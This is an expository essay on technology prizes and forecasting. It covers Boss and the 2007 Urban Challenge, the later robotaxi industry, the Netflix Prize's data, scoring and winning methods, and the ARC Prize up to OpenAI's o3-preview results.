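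Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe, won the 2007 Urban Challenge. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how its software planned in three layers. The top layer compared routes to the next checkpoint and picked the quickest. The middle layer handled lanes, right of way and recovery from mistakes. The lowest layer generated possible paths for the next few seconds, scored each for smoothness and distance from obstacles and the centre of the lane, and steered along the best. Boss also had to track other vehicles and predict where they would go, which Stanley, the 2005 winner, had not needed to do.

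Boss drove more than 3,000 kilometres in tests over 16 months. The team wrote a playbook of over 250 situations, from an ordinary stop sign to a jammed junction, and used it to check that software changes had not broken anything. During an endurance run, Boss lost all electrical power. The team traced the fault to a two-millimetre gash in a wire, which might have ended its race if they had not found it.

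Boss finished in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds. According to DARPA's current website, it crossed the line first, but according to the archived account, Stanford's car, Junior, crossed a minute earlier. The vehicles had started at different times, and Boss's run was about 19 minutes shorter than Junior's. A bug left Boss waiting behind a vehicle that had already moved off, until Boss turned round and took a detour of 2.7 kilometres. Boss also swerved to avoid an oncoming robot, ended up close to a concrete barrier and stayed there for about a minute, turning its wheels. It got away only because its estimate of its own position happened to shift by two centimetres.

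### From the finish line to a taxi

After the 2005 race, Orenstein (2005) wrote in *Computerized Car Is Champ*, an article in Stanford's alumni magazine, that Stanley had "proved that cars can indeed drive themselves". Thrun told the magazine, "The impossible has been achieved." His team was more careful in its technical paper, acknowledging that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

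The desert course lacked most of what makes driving hard. The other entrants were the only moving objects on it, and when one caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so that it became a stationary obstacle. The Urban Challenge added traffic, but DARPA had closed the streets to everyone else. There were no pedestrians or traffic lights, the weather was good, and the drivers of the other cars were professionals who knew they were sharing the road with robots. Boss's top speed was 48 kilometres per hour. Its software classed anything that moved in a lane or car park as a vehicle and could not otherwise tell types of object apart, so it would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

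The races also demanded far less reliability than a taxi service does. Stanley's 418 miles without a failure made it likely to finish the desert race. But American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, more than a thousand times that distance, so Stanley's record was far too short to show that it could match them. Urmson and colleagues wrote in 2008 that nobody knew how to verify a system that drives in a city, and that large sets of test situations like their own would probably not be enough for cars sold to the public.

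Google started its self-driving project in 2009. In 2015 Chris Urmson, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who had led Boss's technical work and by then ran Google's project, told a TED audience that his team was committed to making sure his eldest son would not need a driving licence when he became old enough for one in four and a half years, which would be late 2019. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, but most cars had a safety driver. It opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win and almost 13 after Boss's. The Chinese company Baidu began charging for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022.

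Waymo's robotaxi service grew slowly for several years and then quickly. By September 2026 it covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each metropolitan area add up to more than 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco (relayed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). In late October the company announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

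Using the state regulator's figures, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars had 201 collisions in the third quarter, or six per million miles, counting any contact however slight. Nearly 48 per cent of the miles were driven without a passenger.

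Waymo's remote staff still assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about once every 200 miles. The Boss team had suggested this arrangement in 2008, estimating that Boss might have asked for help three times in the final, or about once every 18 miles. The two figures are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a service can open well before its cars can handle everything alone. The paid rides of 2020 are therefore an imperfect marker of when cars could "drive themselves".

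The service also loses a lot of money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That loss is over 370 times the $5.5 million that DARPA paid in prizes for all three races.

### Did the races create the industry?

In DARPA (2014), the Marine liaison officer Scott Wadle called the thinking that newcomers brought to the first race "the spark that has triggered major advances" in driverless ground vehicles. The best evidence for this view is the entrants' later careers. Thrun founded Google's project and hired Urmson and Mike Montemerlo, who had led the work on Stanley's software. The project also recruited Anthony Levandowski, whose team had entered a driverless motorcycle in the desert races. Dmitri Dolgov, from Stanford's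 2007 team, later became Waymo's co-chief executive.

Many of the competing companies have similar origins. Urmson left Google and in 2017 co-founded Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, with Drew Bagnell, another member of the Boss team, and others. Two more of Boss's engineers also started companies. Bryan Salesky co-founded Argo AI, and Dave Ferguson co-founded the delivery-vehicle company Nuro. Kyle Vogt, who had worked on MIT's entry for the 2004 race as a student, co-founded Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016. But Argo closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024, after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

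Most of the leading entrants were already roboticists, so the presence of the same people in so many companies does not prove that the races created the field. Campbell, How and Murray drew on their experience of the 2007 race in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, but they trace rapid progress over some 30 years, beginning long before the first race. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove itself along an empty German motorway at about 90 kilometres per hour. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for 98 per cent of a trip across the United States while its passengers worked the pedals. Stanley's method of learning from a human driver followed an idea that Dean Pomerleau had developed for the Carnegie Mellon vehicles. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a long-standing sceptic of the industry's timetables, often cites Dickmanns's van as a reminder that demonstrations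 can come long before products.

The taxis needed technology and money that the races did not provide. They recognised pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights largely with neural networks trained on large sets of images, which became good enough only after 2012. Google and its successors also spent billions of dollars before they had significant income, more than any prize could have paid. A solved prize guarantees little by itself. Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. DARPA had its desert winner in 2005 and its urban winner in 2007, but the armed forces still fell far short of that goal.

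The races changed who worked on the problem and how. DARPA's report to Congress mentions proposals from people who had never worked with the agency before. The agency later used prizes elsewhere, including in a cybersecurity contest. At the start line, engineers from rival teams could see which sensors worked, and within two years of the last race Google had hired several of the best engineers into one group. Without the races, that group would probably have formed later, if at all. The rules may also have influenced the group's methods. DARPA gave every entrant a map, and Urmson and colleagues concluded from the 2007 race that a car could find its place on a stored map instead of working out the shape of the road as it went. Waymo still maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, which is one reason its service has spread city by city.

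## The Netflix Prize, 2006 to 2009

Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, used a program called Cinematch to predict how customers would rate films and recommend ones they would like. In October 2006 it offered $1 million for predictions 10 per cent more accurate than Cinematch's. Anyone could follow the best score on a public web page for almost three years, whereas outsiders saw only the results of DARPA's desert races.

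| Goal | Task posed | Prize opened | First reached under any rules | First reached under the prize's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict film ratings 10 per cent better than Cinematch | 2006 | 2 October 2006 | 26 June 2009 | 26 July 2009 |

Researchers had tried to predict people's ratings since the 1990s, but the 10 per cent target began with the prize. In June 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, passed that target on the half of the hidden ratings that Netflix scored publicly. This started a final month of submissions, and the same team's last entry won.

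### The ratings and the threshold

Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films between 1998 and 2005. The released data had no rating for nearly 99 per cent of the possible pairs of customer and film. Entrants had to predict about 2.8 million more ratings, which Netflix withheld. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009) note in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* that the data would just fit in a typical laptop's memory, so almost anyone could compete.

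Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If a program predicts 3.5, 4 and 2 stars for three films and the customer gives them 4, 3 and 2, the errors are 0.5, 1 and 0, and their squares are 0.25, 1 and 0. The average square is 0.417, so the RMSE is about 0.65 stars. Squaring makes the one-star error count four times as much as the half-star error.

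Predicting each film's average rating for every customer gives an RMSE of about 1.05 (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*). Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the prize, so the winner had to reach 0.8572, which was 10 per cent lower, or just under a tenth of a star. For this comparison, Netflix trained Cinematch only on the contest data. The working version also used other information about customers and made substantially better predictions.

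### A public half and a private half

Netflix randomly split the withheld ratings into a "quiz" half and a "test" half. Entrants submitted predictions for both without knowing which ratings were in which. Netflix published each entry's RMSE on the quiz half but kept the test score, which decided the prizes, secret. The original rules also required teams to wait a week between entries (Netflix, 2006), though Bell and colleagues later gave the limit as one a day.

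The published scores were still very useful. The leading teams combined many sets of predictions, and to find the best weights they needed to know how closely each set, x, matched the true ratings, y. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explain how they worked this out without seeing a single hidden rating, using the identity

Σxy = ½ [Σx² + Σy² − Σ(y − x)²]

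The team could calculate Σx² from its own predictions and Σy² from the known average and spread of the quiz ratings. The remaining sum, Σ(y − x)², is the number of ratings times the square of the published score.

Weights chosen this way partly fit random variation in the quiz half. Töscher and colleagues estimated that with 800 sets of predictions, this effect alone would make the quiz score about 0.0007 better than the test score. They reduced it with ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights. The winning entry was 10.09 per cent better than Cinematch on the quiz half and 10.06 per cent better on the test half, so very little of the gain came from fitting the leaderboard. But scores on the two halves could also differ by about 0.0007 by chance, so even at 10.09 per cent the team was unsure it had passed the threshold.

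### How the winning methods worked

Much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between customers and between films, regardless of how well a film suits a customer. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of predicting how a customer called Joe would rate *Titanic*. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above the average film, and Joe rates films 0.3 below the average customer, the baseline prediction is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

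Matrix factorisation adds a term for personal taste. It gives every film a short list of numbers, *q*, and every customer a list of the same length, *p*. Each position in the lists is a "factor", such as how romantic a film is and how much the customer likes romance. The program learns all these numbers from the ratings, so some factors have no obvious meaning. Its prediction is

rating = average + film's bias + customer's bias + *q* · *p*

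where *q* · *p* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose there are two factors, romance and violence. *Titanic* has *q* = (1.2, −0.5), and Joe, who likes romance a little and dislikes violence, has *p* = (0.5, −0.4). Then *q* · *p* = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the prediction rises from 3.9 to 4.7.

The lists start out as small random numbers, and the program corrects them one rating at a time. If *e* is the actual rating minus the prediction, it makes two changes:

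*p* ← *p* + γ(*e* *q* − λ*p*)

*q* ← *q* + γ(*e* *p* − λ*q*)

γ sets the size of the step, and λ pulls the numbers towards zero, so that a customer with few ratings doesn't get an extreme profile. If Joe gives *Titanic* only 4 stars, *e* is −0.7. With γ = 0.1, and ignoring λ and any change in the biases, *p* becomes about (0.42, −0.37) and *q* about (1.17, −0.47). The prediction falls from 4.7 to about 4.56. The program does this for all 100 million ratings, and goes through the full set several dozen times.

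Neighbourhood models predict a customer's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films. They calculate how far each of those ratings was above or below its baseline prediction, then average the differences, giving more weight to the more similar films. If Joe rated two such films 1 star and 0.5 stars above their baselines, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the model adds 0.9 to the new film's baseline. Bell and colleagues found that these models detected strong links within small groups, such as the *Lord of the Rings* films, which matrix factorisation missed. Matrix factorisation made better use of everything a customer had rated.

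Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, also allowed each film's popularity and each customer's standards to change over time. He added a separate correction for each customer on each day, since moods vary and several people may share an account. His teammates from Pragmatic Theory found that the number of films a customer rated that day also mattered. Koren suspected that people who rate many films at once are recalling ones they saw long ago, and that they remember a popular film only if they loved it, so its ratings on such days are too favourable.

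Adding this last effect to a baseline that ignored personal taste cut its RMSE on the quiz half from 0.9555 to 0.9278. That beat the 0.9514 of Cinematch, the system Netflix was using, even though the baseline couldn't tailor recommendations to anyone. Koren thought the effect might be noise that a real recommender should remove.

### Why blends grew so large

Koren's best single model scored 0.8762 on the quiz half, an improvement of about 7.9 per cent. The rest of the gain came from blending, or combining the predictions of several models.

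Blending works because different models make different errors, which partly cancel. If two models each have an RMSE of 0.90 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average has an RMSE of √(0.81 × 0.95), or about 0.877. A less accurate model with unusual errors can improve a blend more than another copy of the best model. From the autumn of 2008, the two Austrian members of the winning team, who called themselves BigChaos, trained each new model to improve the blend instead of its own score, even when that made the model itself less accurate.

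Combining more results soon brought smaller gains. *BellKor Algorithm Overview* (2008), a blog post on the 2007 winners' report, quotes the winners as saying that 3 of their results together scored 0.8793, 11 gave an 8 per cent improvement, and all 107 gave 8.43 per cent. The final entry in 2009 combined about 800 sets of predictions. Töscher and colleagues later showed that 18 sets would have been enough to pass 10 per cent on the quiz half, but 11 of those were themselves blends of many models.

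Netflix judged entries on RMSE alone and set no limit on computing, so the only drawback of adding a model was the extra work. A complicated entry beat a simple one if its RMSE was 0.0001 lower. For some of its predictions, the team BigChaos trained 34 versions of a model, one on each computer in its cluster. Limits on program size and running time, like the Hutter Prize's, would have discouraged such complexity.

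### Publishing and merging

Netflix offered a $50,000 progress prize each year for the best entry, if it beat the previous winner's RMSE by at least 1 per cent. Winners had to license their method to Netflix and describe it well enough for another specialist to reproduce their results. Netflix published the description but not the code. Rivals could therefore learn which of the 107 models in the 2007 entry mattered most, and could read the winners' advice to look for substantially different approaches instead of refining one.

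Entrants also shared ideas voluntarily. In December 2006 Simon Funk, the pseudonym of Brandyn Webb, explained on his blog how to do matrix factorisation with the simple updates described above. His method had already scored 0.8914, a 6.3 per cent improvement, and most leading teams later used some version of it. A University of Toronto group that included Geoffrey Hinton published a different approach, based on a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine.

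Blends improve when their models differ, so joining a rival was often the quickest way to a better score. On the last day of the first year, the leader was BellKor, a team made up of Robert Bell, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky of AT&T Labs. Two rival teams merged and tied with BellKor, and would have won the tie because they had submitted 72 seconds earlier. BellKor then used its last entry to win with an improvement of 8.43 per cent, against 8.38 for the merged team.

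Netflix would probably not have paid a progress prize in 2008 if BellKor and BigChaos had not merged. Under the 1 per cent rule, BellKor had to improve on its 2007 score of 0.8712 by 1 per cent, to about 0.8625. Its own blend scored 0.8643 on the quiz half, according to *The BellKor 2008 Solution to the Netflix Prize* (2008). Combining the two teams' results brought the score to 0.8616, according to *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Prize 2008* (Töscher and Jahrer, 2008).

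### A tie after 30 days

Once an entry passed the threshold on the quiz half, the rules gave everyone 30 days to submit better ones. Netflix started this "last call" in an email, reproduced by Slashdot (2009), after BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted an entry on 26 June 2009. The team had by then added Pragmatic Theory, made up of Martin Piotte and Martin Chabbert. The entry scored 10.08 per cent, according to *Netflix Prize contest dramatic finish* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2009).

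The other leading teams responded by combining their results as The Ensemble, and with about a day left they moved ahead on the public leaderboard. Koren explains that his own team spent most of the month on better ways of blending, because a new model was unlikely to change the combined result much, while a better blend made better use of all the models.

BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its winning entry at 18:18:28 UTC on 26 July, according to Netflix's notice in *$1M Netflix Prize goes to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos* (2009). Feuerverger and colleagues report that The Ensemble's last entry arrived 20 minutes later, while Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) puts the gap at 24 minutes. The Ensemble led on the quiz half, by 0.8553 to 0.8554. On the private test half, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos scored 0.856704 and The Ensemble scored 0.856714. Under the rules, Netflix rounded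 both scores to 0.8567, a tie, and gave the prize to the earlier entry. It announced the result on 21 September.

### Forecasting the date from the scores

Netflix itself did not offer a forecast when it launched the prize, writing, "It may take months; it might take years." The leaderboard soon gave outsiders something to work with. These are the improvements over Cinematch on the quiz half:

| Date | Best entry or team | Improvement |
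|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Funk's method (not necessarily the leader) | 6.3% |
| October 2007 | BellKor, first progress prize | 8.43% |
| October 2008 | BellKor and BigChaos, second progress prize | 9.44% |
| Spring 2009 | BellKor and BigChaos | 9.63% |
| 26 June 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 10.08% |
| 26 July 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, winning entry | 10.09% |

A forecaster in October 2008 could have drawn a straight line through the two progress prizes. The score had risen from 8.43 to 9.44 per cent in a year, a gain of 1.01 points, and 0.56 points remained. At the same rate, an entry would reach 10 per cent in about 202 days, around 21 April 2009. An entry first did so on 26 June, 66 days later, so the wait from October 2008 was about a third longer than forecast. The winning entry came a month after the first crossing.

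That is a good result, but other reasonable forecasts from the same scoreboard did much worse:

| Date of forecast | Assumption | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | First year's average pace continues | December 2007 |
| October 2008 | Second year's pace continues | April 2009 |
| October 2008 | Each year's gain shrinks by the same factor | never; levels off near 9.6% |
| Spring 2009 | Pace since October 2008 continues | first half of 2010 |

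Progress was slowing, as the third forecast assumed. By the spring of 2009 the team had gained only 0.19 points in about half a year, and Bell and colleagues wrote that each step was harder than the one before. The score then jumped by 0.45 points within a few months of that article, after Pragmatic Theory joined. The straight-line forecast came close partly because this merger, which could not have been predicted from the scores, made up for the slowdown.

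The date also depended heavily on the threshold. If Netflix had set it at 9 per cent, a team would have won by October 2008. Feuerverger and colleagues think 10 per cent was close to the best possible result on these data, partly because people rate inconsistently. An equal blend of the two tied entries reached only 10.19 per cent. With a threshold of 11 per cent, equally good entries might never have won the prize.

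### What Netflix used

Netflix put two of the methods from the first year into its service, matrix factorisation and the restricted Boltzmann machine. Amatriain, who worked on recommendations there, reports that they scored 0.8914 and 0.8990 separately and 0.88 when combined. The combined score was an improvement of about 7.5 per cent, roughly three quarters of the full winning blend's improvement. Netflix's engineers still had to adapt the methods to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to incorporate new ratings as customers added them.

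Netflix never used the full winning blend. The Next Web (2012) quotes Amatriain and his colleague Justin Basilico, who wrote that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* points out that customers were also increasingly streaming films instead of ordering discs, so Netflix could learn from what they chose and whether they finished it. Precise predictions of star ratings therefore mattered less. Even so, chief executive Reed Hastings told Fortune in 2009 that Netflix had got much more than its money's worth.

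Netflix planned a second contest, with data that included customers' ages, sexes and postcodes. But Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas at Austin had already shown that removing names from the first data set did not make it anonymous. Few people rate the same films at about the same times, so someone who knows a few of a customer's ratings and their rough dates can usually identify that customer's whole record. Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out 99 per cent of the records using eight ratings and dates accurate to within two weeks, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They also matched records to reviews that people had posted under their own names or usernames on the Internet Movie Database.

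In December 2009 a group of customers sued Netflix, and US regulators raised concerns about its plan for a second contest. Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the contest in March 2010.

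## The ARC Prize from its first contest to OpenAI's o3, 2019 to 2024

In November 2019 François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It contains 1,000 grid puzzles, each with its own rule and only about three worked examples. By contrast, entrants for the Netflix Prize had 100 million ratings to learn from, and the ratings they had to predict came from the same customers and films. Researchers now call the first version of the corpus ARC-AGI-1, after "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person.

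| Goal | Task posed | Prize opened | First reached under any rules | First reached under the prize's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 85 per cent of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | November 2019 | 11 June 2024 | December 2024 | never; the contest moved to harder puzzles in 2025 |

The first contest took place in 2020, but the 85 per cent threshold dates from 2024. OpenAI's o3-preview passed that threshold just over six months after the 2024 prize opened and less than six weeks after it stopped taking entries, though on a different hidden set from the one that decided the prize.

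### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, but a program's strength may come from knowledge its programmers put in, or from millions of practice games. With enough of either, a developer can "buy" any level of skill. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the test differs from the practice. He called this last quantity generalisation difficulty and defined it as a ratio:

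generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does the task well enough in new situations, and T is the shortest one that does best on the practice examples. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that would print S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest one that would print S when given T as input. The ratio H(S | T)/H(S) is zero if the simplest rule that fits the practice examples already works on new ones, and close to one if that rule is almost no help. Suppose the practice examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule is that numbers above zero are true, and it fails if the next example is −0.1, labelled "true".

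Nobody can calculate H exactly in general, so ARC only approximates the idea. Chollet wrote most of the puzzles by hand to make them hard to practise for, and tried to require only knowledge that people have from infancy, such as what an object is, how to count to about ten, and simple geometry. His formula counts knowledge and practice but leaves out computing power, which later complicated the argument over o3.

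### What a puzzle looks like

*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes an easy puzzle with three examples. Each input grid has a few scattered coloured cells. The output adds four yellow cells at the corners of every red cell and four orange cells along the sides of every blue cell, and leaves cyan and magenta cells unchanged. The solver receives a new input grid and must draw its output.

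Grids can be up to 30 cells wide and 30 high, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver chooses the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and an attempt with any wrong cell earns no credit. Chollet at first allowed three attempts at each test grid, but the 2024 contest allowed two.

Chollet published 400 training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles, and kept 200 hidden. By 2024 the organisers were using 100 of the hidden puzzles as the private set, which decided the prize, and the other 100 as a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models.

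The organisers considered thresholds as high as 95 to 100 per cent for the grand prize before settling on 85, which ARC Prize (2024) called "somewhat arbitrary". At launch they had wrongly described 85 per cent as the average human score on the public evaluation puzzles, relying on research that had tested people only on the easier training puzzles. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) cites a study in which the average person solved 60.2 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, well below the threshold, although 97.8 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one participant.

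### Searching through grid operations, 2020 to 2023

More than 900 teams entered the first contest, on Kaggle in 2020. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. His program had 142 hand-written operations on grids, such as rotating, recolouring or cutting out a shape. It applied them to the example inputs, then applied more operations to the results, until it found a combination that turned every example input into its output. It then applied that combination to the test grid.

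This method can find a rule only if the author's operations can express it, and the number of combinations to search grows very quickly. With 142 operations there are about 20,000 chains of two, 2.9 million chains of three and 400 million chains of four. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) gives three puzzles that are simple for a person, and Wind's program failed two of them.

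Yet brute-force search worked better than the winning score suggests. Between them, the teams in 2020 solved 49 per cent of the private puzzles, and every team that solved any of them used some form of brute-force search. ARC Prize (2024) concluded that a large part of the test gave little information about general intelligence. Chollet had hoped in 2019 that public contests would expose such shortcuts, but this private set stayed in use until the end of 2024.

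Lab42, a non-profit laboratory in Davos, ran two more contests, the "ARCathons", with Chollet. Michael Hodel won in 2022 with another hand-written set of grid operations. The team MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, won in 2023 with an early form of test-time training, which adjusts a neural network to each puzzle. By the end of that year the best score on the private set was about 33 per cent, a rise of about 13 points in three and a half years. At that rate it would have reached 85 per cent around 2038.

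### The rules of 2024

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize in June 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the grand prize for reaching 85 per cent was $500,000 at launch. It was later $600,000. The organisers also offered progress prizes for the best scores and for papers.

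Each entry ran as a Kaggle notebook on one P100, an older Nvidia graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, for up to 12 hours, or about seven minutes for each of the 100 puzzles. Knoop and Chollet had doubled the computing allowance because the record entry of 2023 had used all its time, but they kept a cap because they thought an entrant could otherwise win by brute-force search. They blocked internet access to prevent cheating and keep the puzzles secret.

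Winners had to put their code in the public domain. If someone beat the test privately, the contest would continue until someone else reproduced the result openly.

The organisers added a public leaderboard for systems that needed the internet, but it offered no prize money in 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet and colleagues, 2024) gives the leaderboard's computing limit as about $10,000, compared with about $10 for a contest entry.

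### Training on each puzzle

Most of the best contest entries used test-time training. The entrant starts with a language model and trains it on many grid puzzles, written out as rows of numbers that stand for colours. This teaches the model what such puzzles are like, but it has not yet been trained on the hidden ones.

When the program opens a hidden puzzle, it turns the examples into practice material. With the red-and-blue puzzle, it can set aside the third example, show the model the first two, and have it predict the third output, which the puzzle provides. Setting aside each example in turn gives three small puzzles with known answers. Rotating and reflecting these gives 24 versions, because a square grid has eight orientations, and swapping colours or reordering the examples produces many more. These changes preserve the underlying relationship between input and output.

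The program briefly trains the model on these versions, which changes its weights to suit this one puzzle. It then asks the model for the real answer in several orientations, returns each answer to the original orientation, and submits the two most common. For the next puzzle, it starts again from the original model.

Cole and Osman measured what each step added on the private set, using a medium-sized model:

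| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 5% |
| With voting across orientations | 13% |
| With voting and test-time training | 39% |

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. On 80 public puzzles, test-time training raised a small model's score from 5 to 29 per cent. They trained only a small add-on to the model for each puzzle, using at most 250 practice items.

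The ARChitects, the team of Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, improved how the answer is chosen. A language model writes a grid one cell at a time and cannot go back, so it may make an early mistake and still give high probabilities to the cells that follow. Their program collected every answer to which the model gave more than a set probability. It then rotated and recoloured the whole puzzle, used the model to calculate each answer's probability in each version, and multiplied the results for each answer. For example, if a wrong grid has probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1 in three versions, its product is 0.001. If the right grid has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, its product is 0.015, so the program chooses it even though the wrong grid was more probable in the first version.

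These systems still needed a lot of practice beforehand. Chollet had tried to choose puzzles that nobody could mass-produce, but Hodel wrote generators that produce endless variants of all 400 training puzzles, and the ARChitects trained on those variants. By Chollet's definition, skill that takes more practice to acquire is weaker evidence of intelligence.

### Having a language model write programs

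A third approach was to have a language model write a program for each puzzle. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman describes asking Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for many short Python functions that might turn the inputs into the outputs. His system ran each function on the examples, picked those that came closest, and asked the model to improve on them. The model wrote up to 500 functions per puzzle.

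A program has the advantage that the system can check it against the examples, which it can't do with a grid drawn directly for the test input. A program that gets any example wrong is faulty, but one that passes them all may still implement the wrong rule.

Berman's system led the public leaderboard at the end of the 2024 contest with 53.6 per cent on the semi-private set. It was ineligible for the prize because its model ran on Anthropic's servers. The offline rule and the small graphics card affected the three methods differently. Hand-written search needs no language model. Test-time training can greatly improve a small one, and Akyürek and colleagues found that after such training a model with one billion parameters did as well as one with three billion. But writing good programs depended on a strong general model, and the strongest were available only online. Cole and Osman's own small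 model did worse when it wrote code than when it produced the grids directly.

Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second in the contest, draws a similar contrast in *05 Solution Summary*, which he wrote under the name ironbar. He notes that the best contest entries adapted to new puzzles by learning, while the best online systems adapted by searching.

Until December, however, the cap on computing seemed to have little effect on scores. The best score with about a thousand times the computing budget was almost the same as the contest winner's. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a test-time training system from MIT and Cornell scored only 47.5 per cent on the less restricted public leaderboard.

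### The highest score did not win

When entries closed in November 2024, 1,430 teams had made 17,789 submissions. MindsAI had the highest score on the private set, 55.5 per cent, but did not publish its code, so the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5 per cent. Barbadillo had the third-highest score, 40 per cent, and so took second prize. The organisers paid $50,000 for scores and $87,500 for papers, and nobody won the grand prize.

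The openness rule therefore changed who won but had little effect on the winning score. The method still became public. Franzen and colleagues credit Cole with first suggesting test-time training for ARC, so the prize went to a published version of an approach that MindsAI had pioneered. The organisers acknowledged that the rule did not suit start-ups, several of which had changed their plans to work on ARC. In 2025 MindsAI published its code and won $5,000 for third place.

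On 6 December 2024, ARC Prize announced the results and wrote that the test's survival through five months of the contest was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". OpenAI's score came out two weeks later. *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI* had already objected that the prize measured what open-source developers could do rather than what any AI could. For a forecaster, this objection was correct. The unclaimed prize showed that no open system running on $10 of computing had reached 85 per cent, but it was almost no evidence of what a large company could do.

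### o3-preview

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI and ARC Prize announced the results of an early version of o3, a "reasoning" model that produces long chains of intermediate text before it answers. The testers ran it on the semi-private puzzles at two levels of computing. These figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with costs as the organisers recalculated them a year later:

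| Run | Answers generated per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower computing | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 |
| Higher computing | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The organisers revised the costs because OpenAI had not set a price for the model when they tested it. The cheaper run was within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and took first place there. The more expensive run used 172 times as much compute and cost about 45,000 times as much as the contest allowed. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

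Neither run could have won the prize, because OpenAI had not released the model and ran it on its own servers. The company released a model called o3 in April 2025 but confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

### What the result showed

Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough". Language models had taken four years to go from 0 per cent, with GPT-3, to 5 per cent, with GPT-4o, so he did not think that larger models of the same kind would have reached o3's score. He thought that older models retrieve a memorised procedure that suits the question, and speculated that o3 could combine parts of what it had learned into a new procedure, written in ordinary language, and then follow it. He did not consider o3 to be AGI. Even the more expensive run failed about 9 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that are easy for people, and he expected o3 to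 score below 30 per cent on the next version of the test.

One objection was that OpenAI had trained the model on about 300 puzzles, three quarters of the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody could say how much it had helped. OpenAI staff denied having fine-tuned a special version for the test, but the puzzles could still have been part of the model's general training. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Chollet had written in 2019 that developers could use the training set to teach a system the basic concepts, and the contest's entrants had trained on it far more intensively. But the training does make the comparison with GPT-4o unfair, since earlier models had no such preparation.

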